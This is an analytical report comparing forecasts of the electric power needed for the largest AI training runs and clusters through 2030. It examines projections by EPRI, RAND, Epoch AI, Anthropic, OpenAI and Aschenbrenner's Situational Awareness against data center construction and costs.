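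The rounded growth rate for power doesn't quite reproduce the projection. Doubling every year from 300 MW in March 2025 would give 11.4 GW by June 2030. The team also expresses the trend as a doubling every 13 months, or growth of about 1.9 times a year, which gives 8.6 GW and rounds to the projected 9 GW. Dividing growth in performance by growth in efficiency gives a similar 7.9 GW. The uncertainty is much larger than these differences. Growth of 1.6 times a year, the bottom of the interval, would give 3.5 GW, and 2.2 times would give 19 GW.

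The projected cluster would use 4,500 W per chip, three times as much as Colossus. Its hardware would cost $200 billion and its buildings about $90 billion more. The team still considers the money and the chips attainable. It estimates that 2 million chips would be between 1 and 27 percent of 2030 production, and it points to OpenAI's plan to spend up to $500 billion on its Stargate data centers over four years. It expects power to be the main constraint. It considers a 2 GW cluster in 2028 "likely feasible" but thinks 9 GW at one site would be far more difficult, because no known industrial facility uses that much.

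### How much depends on Colossus

The starting point affects the projection even more than the growth rate does. Between 2022 and mid-2024, the fastest systems in the dataset needed about 40 MW. By March 2025, Colossus needed 300 MW, an increase that would have taken more than three years at the trend rate. A projection from the leading system of June 2024, a Meta cluster with about 25,000 chips, would have reached less than 2 GW in June 2030 at the same growth rate.

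That lower figure is probably an underestimate. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so it may have missed a larger cluster in 2024, and construction since then has shown that Colossus was not an exception. Still, the comparison shows why EPRI preferred to start from a fitted line.

Other choices probably made the growth rate too low for forecasting AI training. The ten fastest systems include government machines, whose performance grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. Company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and companies carry out nearly all large training runs. If efficiency improved equally in both groups, the company trend would lead to about 12 GW in June 2030 instead of 8 or 9. Gaps in the data may add to the bias, because governments disclose their systems more readily than companies do. The dataset includes about half of Meta's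 capacity and none of Apple's.

The choice of 2019 as the first year has the opposite effect. The team found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend but left them out of the regression because its data for those years were too limited. It acknowledges that including older systems would probably have lowered the growth rate for the number of chips, and the same presumably applies to power.

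### Why slower growth leads to the same figure

Put side by side, the forecasts differ in almost everything except the result:

| Forecast | Subject | Starting point | Yearly growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Largest training run | 44 MW at the start of 2025, implied by its growth rate | 2.8 times | 8 GW in 2030 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Largest cluster | 300 MW in March 2025 | 1.9 times | 9 GW in June 2030 |
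| EPRI, central estimate | Largest training run | 80 MW at the start of 2025 | 2.6 times | 9.5 GW at the start of 2030 |

Colossus needed almost seven times as much power as RAND's implied starting point, but RAND's forecast grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, compared with 1.9 for the cluster trend. Over five years, the faster growth makes up a factor of about seven, so the two differences nearly cancel. The comparison also depends on the end date, because the cluster trend gives only 6.6 GW at the start of 2030 and adds another 2 GW in the five months to June.

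*Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that its 9 GW "matches" RAND's estimate, but the match is weak evidence for either figure because the two use different starting points and growth rates. If power grew from Colossus's 300 MW at RAND's faster rate, it would reach about 45 GW at the start of 2030. If it grew from RAND's 44 MW at the slower rate of the cluster trend, it would reach only 1.1 GW.

The growth rates differ mainly because training runs have been getting longer. Run duration has grown 1.4 times a year and cluster power about 2.0 times. If duration stopped growing and compute stayed on its trend, power would have to grow 2.8 times a year, which is RAND's rate. The match is exact partly because of rounding, but the relationship is real. According to the analysis behind the cluster trend, runs would last 16 months in 2030 if duration kept growing at its past rate, which is longer than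 the optimum that Sevilla and colleagues calculated. The cluster projection is not adjusted for this.

The two forecasts therefore correspond to different answers to the question EPRI left open. RAND's growth rate fits a future in which developers buy whatever chips they need to keep compute on its trend, and the cluster trend fits one in which they keep expanding their clusters at the old pace. Because the second forecast needs no assumption about compute, it is the safer guide to what companies will build but is less informative about how they will train their models.

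The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, concludes that staying at the forefront of AI will probably require the ability to build 5 GW clusters within five years. That is less power than EPRI's central estimate, even though IFP cites faster growth in training compute, about 5 times a year compared with EPRI's 4.2. IFP's figure is a target for American infrastructure policy, so it indicates what the country should be able to build rather than what one training run will use.

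### From the largest cluster to the largest run

A forecast for the largest cluster is also a forecast for the largest training run only if a developer uses the whole cluster for one model, which developers usually have not done. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compares the largest clusters with the largest runs by dividing each run's compute by its duration and assuming that the chips achieved 40 percent of their theoretical speed. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest runs required.

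Part of the gap comes from the number format. The team rated each cluster at its highest speed in any common format, which for recent chips means 8 bits, although developers trained most large models in 16 bits. Correcting for this would reduce the gap to about a factor of five. The rest is presumably because clusters also ran other jobs, such as smaller models, experiments and inference.

Grok 3 is a counterexample. Its training took an estimated 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would perform almost exactly that many operations in 120 days, and Colossus had 100,000 H100s in its first stage. The compute estimate probably relied on the same chip count, so the match doesn't prove that xAI used every chip, but the reported details of the run are consistent with a developer using an entire record cluster for one model.

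The performance required for the largest training runs has grown 3.4 times a year, slightly faster than the 3.0 times a year of the largest company clusters, though the difference is not statistically significant. If the difference persisted, the tenfold gap of early 2025 would shrink to about fivefold by June 2030, and the largest run would use less than 2 GW when the largest cluster was 9 GW. If developers instead follow xAI's example, the run could use the full 9 GW, or more with distributed training, which OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4.5.

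### What companies had built by late 2026

Construction has so far kept ahead of the cluster trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record IT power of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 MW. By November, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle led with 1,037 MW, although Epoch AI still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center in a comparison of computing capacity. The rankings can differ because some chips deliver more computing per watt than others.

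New Carlisle has a power capacity of 1.1 to 1.3 GW after adding 10 to 30 percent for cooling and other overhead. The cluster trend implies about 0.9 GW for November 2026 and doesn't reach New Carlisle's level until the spring or summer of 2027, so the record was five to eight months ahead of the projection. In early 2025, the team that made the projection knew of no existing campus above 1 GW.

If the record keeps doubling every ten months, the largest site will have about 14 GW of IT power at the start of 2030 and 20 GW in June. At the older pace of one doubling every 13 months, it will have 8 GW and 10 GW on those dates. The slower projection deserves more weight because it relies on six years of data, while the faster one relies on just over two years and a handful of sites. Epoch AI extends its own analysis of the faster pace only through 2028.

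Plans for Stargate show how a company can reach 9 GW without building a 9 GW cluster. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that the project would exceed 9 GW by 2029, spread across seven US sites averaging about 1.3 GW each. Only 0.3 GW was operating at the time, all in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI could still connect several sites for one training run, but the total capacity doesn't imply that it will.

### The missing data on training runs

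None of these records measures a training run because, according to Epoch AI, operators may use a data center "to experiment on, train, and deploy AI models". Developers have mostly not published the training compute, or the number of chips and days, that outsiders would need to estimate how much power it took to train the leading models of 2026.

*Power & grid demand*, an anonymous website that republishes Epoch AI's data on models, shows the gap. In mid-2026, the three largest training runs it listed were still Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, all from 2025. The eight largest included no flagship model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released in 2026. A third-party copy is weak evidence, but Poleg's chart of August 2026 suggests the same gap.

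The size of the newest data centers can't fill this gap, because a later model doesn't always use more training compute. On the same list, GPT-5's training compute is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a sixth of the figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier. OpenAI had access to more computing capacity by the time of GPT-5 but apparently didn't use it for a larger run.

Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At 40 percent of theoretical speed, that hardware could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, ten times the figure for Grok 4. If training compute grew 4.2 times a year from Grok 3, it would reach the same number in November 2026. Colossus 2, the largest site, would therefore have roughly enough capacity to keep training compute on its long-term trend, provided that xAI devoted all of it to one model for more than three months.

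Such a run would use about 1 GW, the amount RAND forecast for 2028. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run in 2027 could be bigger, using around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, if the trend in training runs continued. That would take 2.2 to 2.8 GW with Nvidia's B200 chips, which use 2,000 to 2,500 W each including overhead, and less with more efficient chips. No site had that capacity in November 2026, so a run of this size in 2027 would require either the largest site's capacity to double again or several sites to work together.

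## Anthropic's 5 GW figure in its papers for the US government

Anthropic expected very large training runs sooner than EPRI or RAND did. In 2025 it twice told the US government that training a single model would take about 5 GW. The first time, it expected this by 2027, and the second time, in 2028. RAND's forecast for 2028 was up to 1 GW. Anthropic published no calculation for its figure, so outsiders have to judge it by comparing it with other forecasts and with data center construction, and by considering why the company published it.

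### Three versions of the forecast

In March 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its submission that by 2027, training a single frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) would require "networked computing clusters drawing approximately five gigawatts of power".

Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a report with proposals for the executive branch, gave a slower schedule. The company now expected one training run to need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW data center in 2028. This cut the 2027 figure by 60 percent and delayed 5 GW by a year. The chapter on energy demand gives no reason for the change.

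In February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. In that announcement it wrote, "Training a single frontier AI model will soon require gigawatts of power", but gave neither a year nor an exact amount. This is compatible with both of the July figures. The vaguer wording isn't necessarily a retreat from them, because an announcement about electricity bills had little need for a precise forecast.

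The company's figure for the whole country changed in a similar way:

| Date | One training run | US AI sector |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 5 GW by 2027 | 50 GW of additional power by 2027, as a national target |
| July 2025 | 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028 | At least 50 GW of capacity by 2028 |
| February 2026 | "Gigawatts", "soon" | At least 50 GW "over the next several years" |

The 50 GW figure stayed the same, but its date moved later twice and its meaning changed. In March it was the power the country should add for AI, and in July it was the total capacity American AI would need.

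### From networked clusters to data centers

The March wording, "networked computing clusters", could mean that the 5 GW would be at one site or spread across several sites that work on one run through distributed training. The July wording, "data centers", suggests one site per run. Anthropic also wrote in July that developers train the largest models primarily within single data centers, and it expected the country's training capacity to be "split across several locations".

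A 5 GW data center might be a group of neighboring campuses rather than a single site. According to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, warehouses about 20 miles apart can work together as one cluster.

The difference matters to utilities, which would find it much harder to deliver 5 GW to one place than 1 GW to each of five. Asterisk describes American sites that could support even 1 GW as scarce. The difference also matters to Anthropic's proposals. The company asked the government to lease federal land for data centers, to speed up short transmission lines to selected sites, and to keep the option of requiring utilities to connect projects that are critical to national security. Developers would need this help less if they could easily spread a run over many ordinary sites instead of finding a huge supply in one place.

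Anthropic also changed its wording from power draw to capacity. In March it forecast clusters "drawing" 5 GW, while the July report's summary mentions data centers "with 5-gigawatt capacity". Training usually draws no more than about 80 percent of the equipment's rated power, so a draw of 5 GW would require more than 6 GW of capacity. Anthropic probably didn't intend the distinction, but taken literally, the March forecast was for more capacity as well as an earlier date.

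A third difference is that Anthropic attached a condition to the July figures. The report gives them as what the company would use "if the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential". The post announcing the report omits this condition and projects that the 2 GW and 5 GW data centers "will be needed". With the condition, the figures describe how much power Anthropic would use if it could get it, and Anthropic argued in the same report that the country was not on track to supply it. EPRI's forecast also leaves out limits on supply, so the two are comparable as forecasts of demand.

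### How one run of 5 GW leads to 50 GW

Anthropic reached its national figure in two ways. In the post, it started from a single 5 GW training run and assumed that each American company competing at the frontier would need about as much power as it did. Four or five such runs would need 20 to 25 GW. Anthropic then assumed that inference would need at least as much power as training, which brings the total to at least 40 to 50 GW. The total reaches Anthropic's figure of "at least 50GW" only if training needs the full 25 GW or inference needs more power than training.

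The multiplication also counts only each company's largest training run. Smaller training jobs and experiments would raise the total. On the other hand, the companies might not all have 5 GW by 2028. Anthropic knows its own plans but had to guess at its competitors' plans.

In the report, Anthropic started from outside estimates of the power needed for all AI computing. SemiAnalysis had forecast 56 GW of IT power for AI in the United States by 2028, or 62 to 73 GW with cooling and other overhead of 10 to 30 percent. RAND had forecast 117 GW worldwide for the same year, which suggests somewhat under 60 GW for the United States, since the country accounts for almost half of the electricity that data centers use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected American data centers of all kinds to use 74 to 132 GW in 2028. Anthropic concluded from these estimates that the country had to be ready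 to operate at least 50 GW for AI.

This second calculation supports the 50 GW total but not the 5 GW for a single run, because it doesn't show how much of the total one run will use. For example, Anthropic cited RAND's worldwide total for 2028, but RAND's forecast for a single run that year, which Anthropic didn't cite, is a fifth of Anthropic's.

Anthropic's national figure of 50 GW by 2028 was ambitious in 2025. EPRI estimated American AI capacity at 5 GW that year and expected it to pass 50 GW by 2030, two years after Anthropic's date. Newer data make 50 GW look easier to reach. If half of the roughly 30 GW that AI used worldwide at the end of 2025 was in the United States, American capacity would have to grow by about 50 percent a year to reach 50 GW at the end of 2028, which is slower than the 60 to 70 percent that EPRI's projections assumed.

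### The evidence that Anthropic cites

Neither paper gives a starting point, a growth rate, a type of chip or a run duration for the 5 GW. In March Anthropic wrote only "we project". In July it said the figure was in line with "our own projections". It also cited unpublished internal research, but for the more general claim that models improve predictably with more computing power and energy.

Anthropic also wrote that leading developers and other experts expect a single training run to require a 5 GW data center by 2028 to 2030. It cites one source for the developers and another for the experts, each in a footnote, but both sources make slightly weaker claims.

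For the developers, the footnote cites *Powering AI data centers* (2024), an overview of energy policy by the law firm DLA Piper. In the only relevant sentence, the firm writes that leading AI companies anticipate data centers that need as much as 5 GW. The sentence doesn't include a company name or a date, or mention training.

The expert source is IFP's 2024 analysis, which is much more detailed. IFP based its figure of 5 GW clusters by 2030 on growth in training compute and the plans of American companies. It thought these clusters would probably span several data centers, perhaps in different places. Its only basis for the earlier date of 2028 is a press report about a supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning. IFP's analysis therefore supports the size of Anthropic's figure better than its date or the idea of a single site.

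Both sources also draw on the developers, since DLA Piper describes what companies anticipate and IFP relies partly on their plans. The US government's expectation may come from developers too. In January 2025, two months before Anthropic's first paper, Fortune (2025) quoted the White House official Tarun Chhabra, who expected leading developers to want as much as 5 GW at a data center for training "by around 2028". DLA Piper reports that the White House had met with AI companies and utilities about energy for data centers the previous September, so officials could have heard the number then. When developers, officials and analysts all mention 5 GW, they may be repeating a few companies' plans, so their agreement is not strong evidence for the figure.

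### How fast power would have to grow

Anthropic's forecasts imply growth rates that can be compared with EPRI's range of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. The result depends on the starting point, which can be Grok 3's 150 MW or EPRI's trend line at 80 MW, both at the beginning of 2025. It also depends on whether "2028" means the start or the end of the year:

| Forecast | Date | Yearly growth from 150 MW | Yearly growth from 80 MW |
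|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025: 5 GW | Start of 2027 | 5.8 times | 7.9 times |
| March 2025: 5 GW | End of 2027 | 3.2 times | 4.0 times |
| July 2025: 2 GW | Start of 2027 | 3.7 times | 5.0 times |
| July 2025: 2 GW | End of 2027 | 2.4 times | 2.9 times |
| July 2025: 5 GW | Start of 2028 | 3.2 times | 4.0 times |
| July 2025: 5 GW | End of 2028 | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |

The March forecast is above EPRI's range on every reading. The July figures fall within it if Anthropic meant the end of each year. Power grows by a factor of 2.5 between the two July figures, close to EPRI's central estimate of 2.6, so Anthropic differs from EPRI mainly in how much power it expects in 2027.

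The growth identity shows what this means for training compute. With the middle of EPRI's ranges for hardware efficiency (1.42 times a year) and run duration (1.15 times), reaching 5 GW by the end of 2028 requires compute to grow by this much each year:

2.4 × 1.42 × 1.15 = 3.9, starting from 150 MW

2.8 × 1.42 × 1.15 = 4.6, starting from 80 MW

Both results are within the range of 3.6 to 4.9 that EPRI derived from past data. For the start of 2028, the same calculation gives 5.3 and 6.5, both above that range.

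Ordinary growth in compute could still produce the earlier date if training runs stop getting longer and efficiency improves by only 33 percent a year, EPRI's lower figure. Compute growth of 4.2 times a year would then raise power by a factor of 3.16 a year, from Grok 3's level to 4.7 GW in January 2028. A developer that expected to keep its runs short, perhaps because of competition, could have arrived at Anthropic's number without assuming that compute growth would accelerate. Whether Anthropic reasoned this way is unknown.

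The central forecasts by EPRI and RAND and the central estimate of the trend in the largest clusters all reach 5 GW in the spring or summer of 2029. Anthropic's date is about half a year earlier if it meant December 2028, and about a year and a half earlier if it meant January 2028.

Anthropic's timetable supports the later date. In an appendix to the July report, the company set target dates for projects on federal land. Data centers and transmission lines would be ready by early 2028 and solar plants by January of that year, but gas and geothermal plants only by late 2028. These targets assume that the government adopts Anthropic's proposals and that supply chains and financing cause no significant delays. The target for gas plants also excludes the wait for turbines. A data center could start with part of its power, but one that depends on new gas plants would be unlikely to have all 5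 GW before the end of 2028, even on this favorable schedule.

Construction up to late 2026 is also consistent with the July figures. New Carlisle had a capacity of 1.1 to 1.3 GW in November. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 2 GW in the spring or summer of 2027 and 5 GW in the summer of 2028. On the older trend of doubling every 13 months, it will still pass 2 GW in 2027 but won't reach 5 GW until around the start of 2029. At either pace, the largest site would have about 3 GW or less at the end of 2027, so the March forecast could come true only if a developer combined several sites. For the July forecast to come true, a developer would have to devote the largest site in the world to one model.

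Anthropic gave no figure for 2030, but its forecast can be extended to that year using EPRI's growth rates. If a run needed 5 GW at the end of 2028, one more year of growth would bring the largest run to 11 to 15 GW at the start of 2030, in the upper part of EPRI's range. If a run needed 5 GW at the start of 2028, two years of growth would bring the largest run to 24 to 42 GW. This ambiguity of less than a year in Anthropic's wording therefore changes the 2030 estimate by more than the difference between EPRI's central estimate and RAND's.

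### What a developer knows and what it wants

Unlike outsiders, a developer knows which chips it has ordered, when its sites will open and how large its next models should be. It can also make its forecast come true by building what it predicted. EPRI had to infer how much power future runs would need from incomplete public data on past ones.

The 2 GW figure probably reflects this kind of knowledge. It matches the planned size of Amazon's campus for Anthropic, which had reached about half that size by November 2026. Neither paper names a site for the 5 GW figure, which may come from negotiations that were still private or from an extrapolation much like EPRI's.

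The company's view of AI progress may also have influenced its numbers. In the March paper, Anthropic expected systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027, the same period in which it expected 5 GW runs. Expecting such fast progress gives a company more reason to plan for very large runs, so the reliability of Anthropic's power demand forecast depends on whether that expectation is right.

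Anthropic also had a clear interest in a high figure and an early date. In March it followed the forecast directly with requests for faster permits and transmission approvals, and warned that developers might otherwise have to move operations abroad. In July it said that China had added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. When the White House published its AI plan later that month, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the commitment to faster permits and noted that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's March submission.

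A developer risks little by overestimating demand in such a paper. If the government makes too much power available, the developer can use less of it, but a shortage could hold back its models. The condition in the July report also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because if no 5 GW run takes place in 2028, Anthropic can answer that the country did not unlock its energy supply.

This interest is a reason to treat the figure with caution, but it doesn't show the figure is wrong. Anthropic cut its forecast for 2027 from 5 GW to 2 GW while still asking for the same kinds of help. A company concerned only with persuasion would have had little reason to do that. Analysts using public data also arrived at 5 GW within a year or two of Anthropic's date.

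Funding was another reason to doubt the 5 GW figure in 2025, but it is a weaker reason now. At Colossus's price of about $23 billion per gigawatt, the hardware for 5 GW would cost around $115 billion. Anthropic says it has since raised $65 billion in a single round, and partners such as Amazon pay for much of the construction.

The 2 GW figure for 2027 is best read as a plan backed by a real project, and the 5 GW figure for the end of 2028 as what one ambitious developer would like to use if there are no delays. The March figure deserves little weight because the company replaced it within months.

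### OpenAI's requests for 5 GW and 100 GW

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to the US government that the country build data centers of 5 GW each, but it did not predict that a single training run would use all of a site's capacity. DLA Piper may have been referring to this proposal when it wrote about the expectations of leading AI companies. If so, Anthropic's evidence for what developers expect was partly another company's request for support.

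Microsoft and OpenAI's reported plan for a 2028 supercomputer is closer to a forecast for one training run, because IFP describes a single machine that would need as much as 5 GW. However, that figure is the machine's capacity, not a forecast of how much power one run would use. OpenAI has since spread its planned US capacity across seven Stargate sites that will average about 1.3 GW each, so it would have to connect about four of them to use 5 GW for one model.

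In October 2025, OpenAI called on the government to help add 100 GW of generating capacity every year, about two and a half times what the United States added in 2024, based on Anthropic's comparison with China. This target is for new power plants across the whole country. It equals the highest forecasts for a single cluster, but OpenAI did not say that one training run would need that much.

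## Essays that forecast clusters of 10 to 100 GW

The best-known forecast of a 100 GW cluster is in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he expects the largest training cluster to need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, also includes a 10 GW figure, but it covers all the computing the leading developer operates.

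Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was close to right. His figures for 2030 are inconsistent, because he budgets $1 trillion for a 100 GW cluster and that would pay for roughly 20 to 30 GW. A 100 GW cluster would cost $4 trillion to $5 trillion, so his forecast depends on whether AI can attract that much money.

### The steps to 100 GW

Aschenbrenner starts from the growth of training compute, which he puts at half an order of magnitude a year. That is a factor of 10 every two years, or about 3.2 a year. He applies this rate to the cluster behind GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, so each of his steps falls in August of an even year:

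| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the cluster | Power | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 0.002% |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 0.02% |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | 0.2% |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 2% |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% |

He gives the share of US electricity only for 2030. The shares for other years follow from his figure for US production, 4,250 terawatt-hours a year. A 10 GW cluster running all year would use 88 terawatt-hours, slightly less than Washington State uses. The 100 GW cluster's power demand equals only a thirteenth of US generating capacity, but it would use a fifth of the country's electricity because American power plants produce on average less than 40 percent of what they could.

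Aschenbrenner's cost figures are for building a cluster, which is far more expensive than renting the chips for one training run. He argues that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that a developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models. His forecast is therefore about clusters, and a single run might use only part of one.

### Constant power per chip

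Power grows faster in Aschenbrenner's forecast than in EPRI's, where it grows 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. At the start of 2030, the date EPRI uses, Aschenbrenner's path is at about 50 GW, compared with EPRI's 4 to 16 GW. Yet the speed of his clusters grows more slowly, at 3.2 times a year compared with the roughly 3.65 times that EPRI's assumptions imply for the largest cluster.

The difference comes from hardware efficiency. Aschenbrenner assumed 1 kW per H100-equivalent throughout, so power rises in proportion to computing capacity. He knew that an H100 needed about 1,400 W including its share of other equipment, so the lower figure allows for some efficiency gains. He expected further gains to be limited once developers were using the lowest-precision number formats, because manufacturing processes improve slowly.

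Efficiency has in fact improved by 26 to 40 percent a year. With EPRI's lower assumption of 33 percent, the power needed for 100 million H100-equivalents after six years of improvement would be:

100 GW / 1.33⁶ = 18 GW

At 26 percent a year the result is 25 GW, and at 40 percent it is 13 GW. Both figures are somewhat too low because they assume that each H100-equivalent needed only 1 kW in 2024. If it needed 1.5 kW, as in Grok 3's cluster, the same computing capacity would need 27 GW in 2030.

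Aschenbrenner's own examples include a rumored 1 GW cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which comes to about 710 W per H100-equivalent.

He replies to this objection in a note to his table, where he writes that after an unexpected breakthrough in efficiency he would expect developers to use the same power and get more computing from it. If they also did this after ordinary improvements, the 100 GW cluster would contain the equivalent of 370 million to 550 million H100s, and computing capacity would grow about fourfold a year. That is close to the past growth of training compute, so the power forecast would not require unprecedented growth in computing. But developers would have to stop making their runs longer, and to pay for several times as many chips as the table suggests.

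### The 1 GW step in 2026

Data centers reached 1 GW almost exactly on Aschenbrenner's schedule. In September 2026 the largest site, Colossus 2, had about 946 MW of IT power, or 1.0 to 1.2 GW with overhead. A year earlier, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) had described the original Colossus as the largest cluster in full operation, excluding Google's multi-data-center networks. The original Colossus had a capacity of about 300 MW, compared with about 350 MW on Aschenbrenner's path at that time.

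This success is weak evidence about 2030, because the error in the assumed power per chip is small in 2026. If an H100-equivalent needed 1,500 W in late 2024 and efficiency improves by 33 percent a year, the requirement falls to 1 kW in early 2026 and to about 270 W by August 2030. Colossus 2 fits this pattern, since it would use 740 to 880 W per H100-equivalent if it had the 1.4 million that Epoch AI expected it to reach in 2026. The assumption of 1 kW was therefore too low in 2024 but is already too high, and by 2030 it would overstate power almost fourfold.

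The match is also only between sites, since no training run on record comes close to 1 GW.

If the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach about 5 GW in August 2028, half of what Aschenbrenner expects, and about 27 GW in August 2030.

### What $1 trillion buys

The cost can be checked against EPRI's calculation of how much capacity large cloud companies could build with the $371 billion they planned to invest in AI data centers in 2025. Roughly half goes to chips, which is enough for about 5 million of Nvidia's B200s at $30,000 to $40,000 each. At close to 2,000 W per chip, they need 10 GW, so a gigawatt costs about $37 billion.

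Other estimates are similar. The 9 GW cluster in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* costs $32 billion per gigawatt if the buildings are included, and SemiAnalysis more recently used $50 billion in an analysis of SpaceX's plans. Aschenbrenner's cluster is much cheaper than any of these:

| Source of the price | Cost per GW | Power for $1 trillion | Cost of 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, for 2030 | $10 billion | 100 GW | $1 trillion |
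| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | $32 billion | 31 GW | $3.2 trillion |
| EPRI | $37 billion | 27 GW | $3.7 trillion |
| SemiAnalysis | $50 billion | 20 GW | $5 trillion |

His price is low because he assumes that the cost of each H100-equivalent will fall but its power use will not. He starts from $50,000 per H100-equivalent, half of it for the chip, and assumes that computing per dollar improves by 35 percent a year. After six years the cost would be about $8,300, so 100 million H100-equivalents would cost $830 billion, which he rounds up to $1 trillion. Because he still assumes 1 kW for each, a dollar would buy hardware that draws about six times as much power in 2030 as in 2024. EPRI expects almost no change in power per dollar, because computing per dollar and computing per watt have improved at similar rates.

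The table in *Situational Awareness* contains two different forecasts. A cluster with 100 million H100-equivalents would cost about $1 trillion and need 20 to 30 GW. A 100 GW cluster would have several times that computing capacity and cost several trillion dollars. Even the smaller cluster would need more power than EPRI's range for the start of 2030, partly because the forecast is for a later date. EPRI's central growth rate gives about 17 GW by August 2030.

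### One cluster as large as the whole industry

A 100 GW cluster would also equal at least 70 percent of the AI power capacity that EPRI projects for the whole world in 2030. EPRI projects 60 GW if investment grows by 5 percent a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence expected, and 100 GW if it grows by 40 percent. Its projection is 120 GW if the growth of installed chips continues at its current trend, and 140 GW if chip production expands rapidly. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts all data centers in the United States, including those without AI, at 31 GW in 2025 and 66 GW in 2027.

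Aschenbrenner expects a far larger industry, with worldwide AI investment roughly doubling every year, from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. By then AI would use as much electricity as the United States now produces, an average of about 485 GW. The largest cluster would use a fifth of that. He thinks its share will rise because he expects a few leading developers to replace the many companies that now have large clusters.

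In an industry of that size, a 100 GW cluster is plausible even if it costs $4 trillion or $5 trillion. The main disagreement with EPRI is therefore about total spending, and Aschenbrenner argues that past trends are a poor guide to it.

### Can AI revenue break the trend?

Aschenbrenner argues that companies will keep investing as long as each tenfold increase in spending pays for itself. The GPT-4 cluster cost about $500 million and led to billions of dollars in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024. From this, Aschenbrenner extrapolated that a large technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. He considered this more plausible than it sounded, because if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers each paid $100 a month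 for an AI assistant, they would bring in about $140 billion a year.

At that point, AI would be the biggest source of growth for America's largest companies, and each company might invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Further growth would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. White-collar workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so automating even a small part of their work could pay for a trillion-dollar cluster.

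Countries have also invested on this scale before. Aschenbrenner expected AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). British railway companies invested a total equal to 40 percent of British GDP over the 1840s, and China has invested more than 40 percent of its GDP every year for two decades.

Spending since 2024 supports this part of the argument. His path implies about $270 billion for 2025, less than the $371 billion that EPRI cites for the large cloud companies alone. SemiAnalysis expects Amazon's cloud division, Google and SpaceX to invest $300 billion to $500 billion each in 2027, so together they could reach $1 trillion. EPRI's projections based on investment growth of 5 or 40 percent a year look too low by comparison.

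SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to have built about 10 GW by the end of 2027. A company with that much capacity would still have to add 90 GW in 32 months to own 100 GW by August 2030. At $50 billion per gigawatt, this would cost $4.5 trillion, or $1.7 trillion a year, three to six times what SemiAnalysis expects each of the largest spenders to invest in 2027. If the company wanted to use all 100 GW for one model, it would have to stop serving customers in the meantime or build even more capacity.

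Such spending is hard to explain unless AI replaces a large amount of office work. It would have to do so by about 2028, because developers must order chips and start construction well before a cluster opens. Aschenbrenner thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing only $100 billion or less, in which case the revenue could arrive in time to pay for a trillion-dollar one. If AGI proves harder, he suggests that the trillion-dollar cluster might produce it. Investors would then have to commit trillions of dollars before there was revenue to justify the spending. He also acknowledges that less capable AI may earn money slowly, because companies need time to build it into their work.

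### National security as a source of money

Aschenbrenner also thinks national security could lead a government to fund the clusters, because he expects AGI to be decisive in the rivalry with China. He considers it dangerous to build them in Middle Eastern autocracies, which could seize the data centers or allow others to steal the models.

Whether this would be enough depends on which precedent applies. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4 percent of GDP at their peak, or around $100 billion a year today. At $37 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, a program of that size would add only 2 to 3 GW a year. The United States borrowed over 60 percent of its GDP during the Second World War. The same share today would be more than $17 trillion, enough to pay for several clusters of 100 GW each.

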